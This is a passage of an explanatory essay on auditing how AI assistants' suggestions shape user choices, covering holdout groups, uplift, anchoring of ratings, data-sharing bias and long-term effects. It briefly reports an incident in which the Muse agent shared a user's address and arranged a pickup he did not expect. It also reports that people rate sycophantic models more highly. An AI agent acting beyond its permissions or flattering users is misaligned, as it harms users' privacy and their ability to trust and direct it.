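If the assistant recommends the chain hotel, the loss from a bad stay at the guesthouse grows by Δ₂, and the threshold falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂). If it recommends the guesthouse, the loss from wrongly choosing the chain hotel grows by Δ₁, and the threshold rises to (c₁ + Δ₁)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁).

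Suppose c₁ is 1, c₂ is 3, and each extra cost is 1. The threshold is then 25% with no recommendation, 20% when the assistant recommends the chain hotel, and 40% when it recommends the guesthouse. A traveller who puts the risk of a bad stay at 30%, after considering everything the assistant said, books the guesthouse only if the assistant recommended it.

In the model, people follow recommendations too often and make too little use of their own knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often when overruling it carries a high penalty, and giving none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation gives the person less information, but it also removes the penalty, so they can decide on the merits.

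The model doesn't include an estimate of how large the extra costs are in practice. To measure them, an experimenter could tell two groups the same probability of a bad stay and name a recommended hotel to only one of them. This would probably understate the effect because, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, people may read a recommendation into the probability itself. The researchers call the extra costs altered preferences, but these costs last only as long as the recommendation does. On the next trip, with no advice, the traveller's threshold is 25% again.

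### Preferences that people construct when asked

We have assumed so far that the traveller had a preference before the assistant spoke, but psychologists have long doubted that people generally do. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the answer depends on how the question is asked.

In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher numbers offered more, although the number had nothing to do with the product. They still offered more for the better of two similar products, so someone who saw only the offers might have concluded that these people knew what each product was worth to them.

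If a user has no view about guesthouses until an assistant mentions one, there is no earlier preference for the assistant to predict. Uplift is still well defined, because it compares what people choose with and without the suggestion. But the baseline may not show what users "really" wanted. Users without the suggestion may have chosen from a search page whose order and prominent prices could have shaped their choices just as much.

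One reply is that researchers can measure how stable preferences are. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI model to behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, even though most now used such models much more often. But the researchers had shown people their own words, which makes it easy to agree, and 46.8% chose to edit the text. Asking them to write a new description would have been a harder test.

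Kirk and colleagues also tested how much people's preferences depend on how they are measured. Each participant talked to four models, and the researchers identified a favourite from rankings, ratings, the price the person said they would pay, and behaviour. On average, 65% of the methods agreed on the top model. Ratings and prices agreed 72% of the time, but what people said matched what they did, such as which model they replied to first, only about 30–39% of the time, which is not far above chance with four models.

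A preference can also be stable but hard to detect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed how 1,396 people in the original 2023 study rated AI responses. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length. But the researchers had a median of only six conversations per person, so their estimates of these differences were poor, and personal information improved their predictions of choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. An auditor with a similar amount of data per user should look for changes in groups rather than in individuals.

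A holdout group, which never sees the suggestion, shows how often users change their answers anyway. If 20% of that group answer the same question differently a month later, a rate of 22% among users who saw the suggestion is little evidence of influence. A consistent shift in one direction would be stronger evidence, since people who merely answer inconsistently should shift both ways.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

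Recommender systems often collect people's ratings of what they have watched or bought, and use them as a record of those people's tastes. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this assumption in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011). They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known television comedy. Before rating it, all but a control group of 29 saw a number presented as a recommender's prediction of their rating. The researchers had actually chosen the number at random between 1.5 and 4.5 stars out of 5.

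People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The published version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the shift grew in proportion to the distortion of the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. The researchers had told some participants that the system was at an early stage of development, and the fact that this warning made a difference suggests that people were not simply drawn to any number on the screen.

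However, a user's rating can change without their taste changing. Two people who enjoyed a programme equally might give it three stars or four, and seeing a predicted rating could affect which number they pick. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same researchers found that showing the prediction as a graphic with no number reduced the bias but did not remove it. Part of the bias came from the prediction using the same scale as the rating.

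*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports a shift in how much people would pay, rather than in what they chose. In three experiments with digital songs, the researchers assigned recommendations at random or deliberately altered them, and this changed how much people were willing to pay. It did so even when people had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price, so the effect didn't depend only on their not having heard the song. But the experiments measured responses at the time, so they don't show whether people who offered more for a song went on to play it more often or to like similar songs.

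The shift in ratings makes the system's accuracy harder to measure, even if tastes stay the same. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars but gives it 3.5 after seeing the system's prediction of 4.5. Showing the prediction has reduced its error from 1.5 stars to 1, and the system then trains on the 3.5. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, use the term "preference pollution" for the influence of recommendations on the ratings people give afterwards.

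Correcting the ratings later works badly. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) attributes this to an effect that probably varies a great deal between users and items. Collecting the ratings without showing a prediction is better. In an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues, people re-rated films they had already rated. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but shifted toward a "prediction" set one point above or below their original rating.

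### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day randomised trial in collaboration with OpenAI for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned personal topics to one group and non-personal topics to another, and let a third group talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person or both.

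| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a person, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group, a difference of 12.8 points. Even after the month, far more people in the personal group would choose a person than would choose AI. Since every group used ChatGPT, the trial measures the effect of the topic and can't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

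Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the personal group would already choose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, that gap is more than three standard errors, so dropout is a more likely explanation than chance. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. People who dislike telling a chatbot about their lives had more reason to quit if their assigned topics were personal. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial answer and still found a clear effect, but the people who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

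Shi and colleagues describe the result as a shift in preferences. The trial doesn't separate a shift in preferences from the effect of new information, and two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest that information played a part. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI then rated it about 1 point higher for emotional support, on a 7-point scale, than they had expected to. Someone who has always wanted a supportive listener may choose differently after finding AI more supportive than they expected, even if what they want hasn't changed.

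In those experiments, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and about 62% of the stranger group had chosen AI, so the share barely rose in the AI group but fell in the stranger group. Most of the 25-point gap therefore seems to come from people who warmed to talking to a human, although the before and after questions weren't identical. A third group with no conversation would have shown whether this is right.

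The month-long trial ended with a survey, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted after the daily conversations stopped. It also relied on what people said they would do. A stricter test would record whom they turned to over the following months.

### Priorities that shift for one task

A shift that appears immediately can disappear quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas, one after another, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to help people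 think, without recommending anything or advocating any values.

The questionnaire asked people to rate how much they resembled various descriptions, from 1 to 6. The preregistered study's main score was the weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, minus the weight they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others.

| Chatbot | Shift towards personal values, compared with the readers |
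|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points |
| Claude | 0.38 points |
| Gemini | 0.31 points |

These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. If Rahman and colleagues had stopped after the second questionnaire, they might have reported that chatbots change people's values. But the third questionnaire provides no evidence that the chatbots changed values in the usual sense of something lasting.

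The cause of the temporary shift is uncertain. People who talked to a chatbot spent a median of about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. The readers also saw AI-written text, so the study measures the effect of conversation compared with reading rather than the whole effect of AI.

Even a brief shift in what a user wants can matter if they make a decision during it. Someone who accepts a job in another city after talking to an AI assistant may return to their old priorities by the evening and still have to move. An audit would miss the shift if it measured only the person's choice or only their lasting preferences.

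### Judging a choice that a suggestion caused

Uplift doesn't measure how well an assistant serves its users. A user who has never heard of the guesthouse can't book it, so every helpful discovery counts as a caused choice. And if the conference hotel is overpriced and there is a better, cheaper one next door, an assistant that suggests the conference hotel to people who were going to book it anyway has an uplift near zero, even though it lets them waste their money. An auditor needs another criterion to judge the influence, and each of the obvious ones has problems.

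The auditor can tell users how the assistant influenced them and who paid for the suggestion, then ask whether they stand by their choice. The researchers in the sponsored-book experiment did something similar. But some people may go back on a choice out of resentment, and others may defend a bad choice to avoid feeling foolish. If the suggestion did change someone's tastes, that person will judge the choice by the new tastes and probably approve of it. Asking people in advance what kinds of influence they would accept avoids this last problem, but few people can foresee the situations they will be in.

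**Later satisfaction** is some evidence that the user was well served, as when a guest is still pleased with the guesthouse a month after the stay. However, the recommendation may have influenced the rating, and a satisfied guest can't compare the guesthouse with a better hotel they never saw. People also give high ratings to things that may be bad for them. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, which flattered them or agreed too readily, even after allowing for the length of the answers. In the study of value priorities, participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict whose priorities had shifted. The auditor can avoid some of these problems by asking about the whole trip, without mentioning the assistant, and by comparing everyone in the suggestion group with everyone in the holdout.

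**An auditor can compare the choice with what the user said beforehand.** If a user asked for somewhere quiet and cheap, the auditor can check whether the suggestion led to a quiet, cheap hotel. This check works best for specific requests. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but that people's general priorities did little to predict which measurable features they rewarded. The check would also count it as a failure when an assistant introduces someone to a kind of hotel they had never considered but turn out to love.

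**Whose interest the shift serves.** The auditor can check whether suggestions move people towards options that pay the assistant's owner, but a hotel that pays commission may also be the best hotel for the user. Influence can also occur without serving anyone, as when chatbots with no instruction to favour any values still shifted people's priorities. Sometimes the user's interest is itself unclear. Someone who starts taking personal troubles to a chatbot may get help at two in the morning when no friend is awake, but may also call friends less often. The company gains a more frequent user either way, so its gain doesn't show whether the user is better off.

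## When does a holdout group give the wrong answer?

Random assignment makes a holdout comparable to everyone else at the start of a test, but it doesn't stop the two groups from influencing each other afterwards. That influence can distort the measured uplift even when the analyst counts the same outcomes over the same period for both groups and the suggestions have no slow, cumulative effects.

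### When the assistant learns from both groups

Suppose users who get the guesthouse suggestion book the place and rate it highly. The assistant uses those ratings to move the guesthouse up in the plain lists it shows the holdout group. Holdout bookings rise from 15 to 25 per 100 users, so the measured uplift falls from 45 to 35 percentage points, even though the suggestion is as effective as before.

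Two algorithms in the same experiment can learn from each other's data, a problem that Brennan, Lin and colleagues named symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In the simplest version of their model, data from either group improve both algorithms equally, so the comparison misses a good algorithm's advantage in producing useful training data.

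Bias in a holdout usually makes the uplift look too small, as it does for the guesthouse. But the holdout's data can also improve everyone else's suggestions, as at Spotify, where the model learns from withheld recommendations. The measured uplift is then larger than the uplift the suggestions would produce without a holdout.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items. They ran experiments on pairs of four algorithms: one that knew users' tastes, one that recommended at random, and two that learned from what users had chosen before. In the worst cases, sharing data exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of almost ten. The researchers then tried three remedies:

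- Train each algorithm only on data from its own group.
- Split the items as well as the users, so that the two groups choose from different catalogues.
- Assign whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm or the other.

All three reduced the bias. In the main comparison, splitting the items worked best and clustering worked least well.

Separating the data makes recommendations worse than they would be after a full launch, because each model learns from fewer users. The loss is greater for the smaller group. If a company gave a 5% holdout a model trained only on that 5%, the holdout's hotel lists would get worse. Fewer people would find the guesthouse unprompted, and the uplift would look too large. As a partial fix, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis. Clustering avoids this loss of quality but gives less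 precise estimates.

They also found signs of symbiosis bias in a real experiment on a large recommender system, which promoted recently published content in only some countries. Use of recent content also rose in the other countries, and it rose most where people's interests overlapped with those in the countries that got the promotion. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation is not rigorous proof.

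A biased test may still identify the better of two algorithms. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, show that this depends on how much each algorithm explores, meaning how often it tries options whose quality is uncertain. Suppose an assistant always suggests the hotel with the best average rating so far. If a guesthouse's first guest has a bad stay, the assistant may never suggest it again, however good it is. But if a second assistant in the same test keeps suggesting the guesthouse, and both learn from the same ratings, the new ratings will correct the first assistant's mistake. The first assistant gets this information without sending its own users to doubtful hotels, so it can win the test and then do badly once it serves everyone.

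Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always suggesting the best option. They prove that the regret of an algorithm that never explores grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm. A test in which the two share data therefore ranks the algorithm that never explores higher, even though it performs worse alone. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the test ranks the two correctly, because sharing data doesn't stop it from trying bad options.

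They propose a check that fits how companies already launch new features, by gradually increasing the share of users who get them. If the average outcome across all users falls as more of them get the apparent winner, that winner may have been relying on the loser's exploration. Even when the ranking is right, the size of the difference, which an auditor needs, may be wrong.

### When users get the suggestion elsewhere

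People who don't get a suggestion from one assistant may ask another. Suppose 40 of every 100 holdout users do, and the second assistant suggests the guesthouse the first would have suggested, just as persuasively.

| Per 100 users | Suggestion group | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the suggestion from any assistant | 100 | 40 |
| Book the guesthouse | 60 | 33 |

Of the 33 bookings, 24 came from the 40 users who heard the suggestion and 9 from the 60 who didn't. The uplift is therefore 27 points instead of 45. This is the right answer for a company that wants to know what its own suggestion adds when rivals exist, but it understates how much AI suggestions influence people in general. If every company ran its own holdout, each might find a small effect even though their assistants together had a large one.

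The 27 points are an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to hear. Dividing by the difference in the share who heard the suggestion gives the complier effect:

27 points / (100% − 40%) = 45 points

Compliers are the people who would hear the suggestion in the suggestion group but not in the holdout. Here they are the 60 in 100 who wouldn't ask another assistant. The calculation doesn't measure the suggestion's effect on the other 40, who may respond differently. It also assumes that being in the holdout affects bookings only by changing whether people hear the suggestion. That assumption would be wrong if the second assistant listed the guesthouse without endorsing it.

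Comparing everyone who heard the suggestion with everyone who didn't would undo the random assignment, because the people who seek a second opinion may be more eager to travel. The analyst also has to find out who heard what, through a survey or a panel of volunteers who share their browsing.

Advice can also spread through friends, which again makes the uplift look too small. Li and colleagues note that people in a control group may buy products they hear about from friends in the treatment group. They also note that the experiment on recent content randomised whole countries to limit such effects. An assistant's developer could randomise households or workplaces, but this requires more users because people in the same household tend to make similar choices.

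### When people leave or refuse to take part

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how AI tools affect programmers' speed (METR, 2026). In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

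By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

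The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures likely understate the speed-up, because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most.

Declining to take part and holding back tasks both happen before the random draw, so the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but those tasks no longer represent all of the developers' work. Dropping out after the draw is more serious because it makes the two groups different. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers give up on the slowest of these tasks, the ones they finish will make working without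 AI look faster than it is.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments that give everyone the same fixed task. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks. Developers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, since they could have to do all their work without AI.

Users can leave an assistant's holdout even though it doesn't depend on volunteers. Suppose 20 of 100 holdout users switch to a rival, and the company can no longer see what they book. Of the 80 who stay, 12 (15%) book the guesthouse. The baseline for all 100 is 12% if none of the 20 who left book it, and 32% if they all do. If 60% of users outside the holdout book it, the uplift is between 28 and 48 points. Reporting 45 points would assume that the people who left book at the same rate as those who stayed. The best remedy is to count bookings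 in records that don't depend on the assistant, such as the hotel's own.

### How many users a holdout needs

A holdout can also mislead because it is too small. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gave a rule of thumb for how many people a trial needs. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls it widely adopted and gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes, which simplifies to

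n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the overall rate at which users choose the option, and δ is the uplift the analyst wants to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result.

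Detecting an uplift of 3 points when p is 0.60, as for the conference hotel, takes about 4,300 users per group. With half that number, the test would miss the uplift almost half the time. Detecting an uplift of 0.3 points when p is 0.03 takes about 52,000 users per group. Companies often make the holdout much smaller than the other group, and it then needs about half as many users as the formula gives. For the 0.3-point uplift, that is about 26,000 users, so a company that holds out 1% of its users would need 2.6 million in total.

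Spending is much harder to measure than bookings, because most people spend nothing and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, advertising cost 14 cents per person and sales averaged $7, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Replacing p(1 − p) in the formula with the square of the standard deviation gives 16 × 75²/0.35², or about 735,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect the effect 74% of the time.

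Only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect the effect of a campaign that just broke even, and only 3 could reliably tell a 50% return from no return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose true return was 25% could easily get an estimate of −20% or 70%. Lewis and Rao caution that these figures, which come from large, established firms, may not apply to small firms or new products. They had already used customers' past purchases to reduce the noise where they could, so an auditor with a modest holdout should count bookings rather than spending.

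### Differences between subgroups

Comparing the uplift in two subgroups takes far more users than measuring the average uplift. Suppose half the users are new and half are returning. Each group has half the data, so the standard error of its uplift is about 1.4 times that of the overall uplift. Subtracting one group's uplift from the other's multiplies the error by about 1.4 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall uplift.

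In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) also assumes that the difference is half the size of the average effect. An analyst then needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the difference, because it is half as large and its error is twice as large. The table applies this reasoning to an average uplift of 3 points when p is 0.60.

| Uplift among new users | Uplift among returning users | Difference | Users needed per group |
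|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 points | 2.25 points | 1.5 points | 68,000 |
| 4.5 points | 1.5 points | 3 points | 17,000 |
| 6 points | 0 points | 6 points | 4,300 |

With 4,300 users per group, the analyst has an 80% chance of detecting the average uplift but only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points. A test this small will find that difference significant only if it greatly overestimates it. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged over three times the true value, so here they would average about 5 points.

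An uplift that is significant in only one of two subgroups doesn't show that the subgroups differ, though analysts sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose the uplift is 4 points among new users and 2 points among returning users, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the uplift among new users is significant, but the difference between the two uplifts is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

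Searching many subgroups makes this worse, because some will differ by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 100 differences, of which 10 are real, with a 10% chance of detecting each real one and a 5% chance of a false positive on each of the others. On average, the auditor will find 1 real difference and 4.5 false ones.

A stricter threshold prevents most false findings. For 20 comparisons, the usual correction divides the 5% level by 20. This raises the 16 in the formula to about 30, so the test needs almost twice as many users. For small tests, Gelman advises researchers to stop looking for significant differences between groups and accept that the estimates are uncertain.

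### When an agent makes the purchase

So far, the assistant has made a suggestion and the user has decided. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can also carry out the purchase, though for now the user still has to approve it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse can compare products after the user closes the app but needs separate approval for each purchase. This may change, since OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

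Users may approve a purchase they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Suppose an agent prepares a guesthouse booking for each of 100 users, and 95 approve it when only 15 would have booked it on their own. The agent caused a net 80 bookings, but counting these as 80 changed minds could greatly overstate its influence on what users think of the guesthouse, because many may have approved the booking just to get the task done. If the agent could book without approval, there would be no user choice to measure.

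An auditor could test how much users' approval reflects their own preferences by randomly varying which of two equally suitable hotels the agent prepares to book. If 95% of users approve the guesthouse and 94% approve the chain hotel, then in practice the agent is making the choice. The agent could also give a random set of users a shortlist instead of a finished booking. If only 55% pick the guesthouse from the shortlist, the 40-point drop from 95% shows how much approval came from the agent making the selection for them.

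Without such tests, the auditor has to rely on indirect evidence:

- **Returns** can reveal purchases that users regret. But sending something back takes effort, and people may keep a product they would never have chosen. The auditor should compare the return rate with that of similar purchases that users were randomly assigned to make themselves.
- **Reversals** include cancelled orders and tasks that the user stops or takes over. They are informative only if users are paying attention. Muse keeps a log of its actions and lets users watch it browse, but someone who delegates a task to save time may do neither.
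- **Prior instructions** show what the user asked for before the agent acted. If 50 hotels are quiet and within the user's budget, though, the instructions permit the guesthouse without choosing it. The auditor can check whether the agent favours hotels that pay commission among those 50.

Instructions can also be unclear about what the agent may do. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup, but the man didn't realise anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or he had already authorised this.

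Holdout results from early users may not apply to later ones. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, so the people who delegate purchases now are probably unusually trusting.

### The ethics of withholding and persuading

A holdout may deny people something useful. Medical researchers usually justify a control group by uncertainty about whether a treatment works, and the same argument supports a holdout for a new kind of suggestion. That argument is weaker once a company has good evidence that the suggestion helps. The power calculation matters here too, because a holdout that is too small deprives people of help without answering the question, and one that is too large deprives more people than necessary. The developers in METR's study could refuse to work without AI, whereas users in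 a company's holdout may not know that they are missing anything. If the suggestions mainly serve advertisers, however, the people in the holdout may be better off.

Testing persuasion requires using it on people. If a company tests whether more insistent wording sells more travel insurance, some people will buy insurance they don't need. Telling participants exactly what the test is about could change how they respond. Asking for general consent in advance reduces this problem, but the people who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse, so the result may not apply to everyone.

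The company could also tell people afterwards and let them undo the choice, as Salvi and colleagues did in the sponsored-book experiment. That is often possible with insurance, which people can cancel, but not with a hotel stay they have already taken.

A company has good reason to test insistent wording that it already uses or is about to introduce. Companies routinely change their wording without asking users, and a company that gives everyone the insistent version exposes more people to it than a test would, without learning how it affected them. This doesn't justify inventing stronger pressure just to see whether it works. If the assistant's current wording is already insistent, the company can give a random group of users a milder version, which measures the effect of the insistence without putting more pressure on anyone.

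## What does a holdout group miss over months of use?

Most holdouts withhold suggestions from people who have already used the assistant for some time. Comparing these people with users who still get suggestions measures the effect of the next suggestion, but not the effect of earlier ones, because both groups received those.

Suppose an assistant suggests one brand of coffee to its users every week. In the first week, 40 in 100 users buy the brand with the suggestion and 12 would buy it without, so the uplift is 28 points. After a year, many users ask for the brand unprompted. The company then withholds the suggestion from a random half of users for one week, and 57 in 100 of them still buy the brand, compared with 60 in the other half. The conference hotel had the same rates, but its guests were going to the conference anyway, whereas most of these coffee drinkers picked up the habit from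 the assistant. In a comparable group that never received the suggestion, only 12 in 100 buy the brand.

| Purchases per 100 users in week 52 | Suggestion this week | No suggestion this week |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion in every earlier week | 60 | 57 |
| No earlier suggestions | 40 | 12 |

The one-week holdout gives an uplift of 3 points and an attributable fraction of 5%. Compared with never making the suggestion, the uplift is 48 points and the attributable fraction is 80%. The confidence test would also be misleading, because the assistant has learned who buys the brand. The baseline therefore rises with the assistant's confidence, and the assistant appears to predict choices that its earlier suggestions caused.

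Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a review of how online companies estimate lasting effects, describe a notation that makes the difference clear. It treats an outcome as depending on the whole sequence of treatments. With 1 for a week with the suggestion and 0 for a week without it, the two comparisons are

one-week holdout: Y(1, …, 1, 1) − Y(1, …, 1, 0)

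full influence: Y(1, …, 1, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 0)

### Designs that measure earlier influence

Each of the following designs compares a different pair of cells in the coffee table.

| Design | Comparison in week 52 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one week's suggestion | 60 − 57 | 3 points |
| Keep a holdout from each user's first day | 60 − 12 | 48 points |
| Give one group a year of suggestions, then withhold them from both groups | 57 − 12 | 45 points |
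| Compare long-term recipients with people who have just started | 60 − 40 | 20 points |

A holdout group that starts on users' first day measures the full influence, and Facebook has shown that a company can maintain one for years. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned some people, when they open an account, to a group that sees almost no advertisements. In 2022 this group made up 0.5% of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside the group and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

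The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. (Four of the researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research.) If advertisements had driven away the users who disliked them most, the remaining users would be more tolerant, and the survey would understate the harm. An assistant's first-day holdout could have the same problem if the suggestions affect who keeps using the assistant. Measuring the suggestions' influence over a year also means withholding them from some people for that year. The company keeps changing the assistant during that time, so the result reflects a series of versions, most of which are no longer in use.

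Switching the groups to the same treatment separates learned effects from immediate ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe doing this for advertisements on Google's search pages. They showed two groups different advertisements, often for about three months, and then treated both groups identically. Any difference in behaviour during this "post-period" must come from what the groups experienced earlier. The analyst gets the result only after the treatment has ended, and will underestimate the learned effect if habits fade before they are measured.

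Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison to follow users' learning as it happened. Each day they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual advertisements, and showed them the new version for that day only. Comparing these users with people who had seen the new version all along isolates the effect of experience, because both groups see the same thing that day. But Google identified users by browser cookies, so people who delete their cookies can end up in a different group. An assistant that requires an account largely avoids this problem.

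In the coffee example, the post-period gives 45 points and the comparison with new recipients gives 20. Both are correct. The 45 points measure how much a year of suggestions raises unaided purchases of the brand. The comparison with new recipients gives a lower figure because a single suggestion already leads many people without the habit to buy the brand.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper on the Google studies, reports that people's willingness to click on advertisements gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked on before. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half, partly because of these results.

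A company can also stagger the start of a suggestion. It divides users into several groups, shows the suggestion to one group immediately, adds another group each week and keeps one group without it. In any week, the analyst can compare users who have had the suggestion for a long time with those who have just started getting it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains that Microsoft rarely does this because it has to plan the schedule in advance and divide its users into many groups, which are small enough to make each estimate noisy.

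They propose getting the same information from an ordinary two-group test:

learned effect = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

Here T_1 and T_t are the treated group's averages in the first period and in period t, and C_1 and C_t are the control group's. For the coffee, this gives (60 − 40) − (12 − 12) = 20 points. If there are n users in total, with variance σ² between them and a correlation of ρ between one user's behaviour in the two periods, the variance of this estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n. For a staggered start with k groups and the same total number of users, it is 2kσ²/n. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the simpler method has a seventh of the variance of the staggered start.

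A test that tracks a suggestion's effect over time counts any change in that effect as learning, which is a weakness. If people are more open to coffee suggestions in winter, a test that starts in summer will make them look as if they had formed a habit. A staggered start avoids this by comparing, in the same week, groups that began at different times. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that seasonal differences are rarely large enough to matter.

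Learning can also shrink an effect. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one for its Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people were clicking in confusion until they learned what the new button did.

### Three routes from a suggestion to a later choice

In a personalised system, suggestions can affect which coffee a user buys in three ways. This week's suggestion may prompt the purchase directly. Earlier suggestions may have changed the user's tastes or habits. They may also have changed the system, which records past purchases and now puts the brand the user bought before at the top of every plain list of coffees.

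*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this effect continued after the campaign ended. The categories of content in people's feeds also changed, which suggests that the recommender had learned from behaviour the campaign produced. An analyst who saw only the lasting effect might have concluded that the campaign had persuaded people.

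The same confusion affects the post-period. Its 45 points combine the user's habit with the assistant's memory, because withholding the suggestion removes neither. To separate them, the company could wipe the assistant's memory of coffee purchases for a random set of users. Suppose that 44 in 100 of those users buy the brand without a suggestion:

| | Purchases per 100 users | Difference | Route |
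|---|---|---|---|
| A year of suggestions, including this week | 60 | | |
| This week's suggestion withheld | 57 | 3 | Direct |
| Memory wiped as well | 44 | 13 | Through the system |
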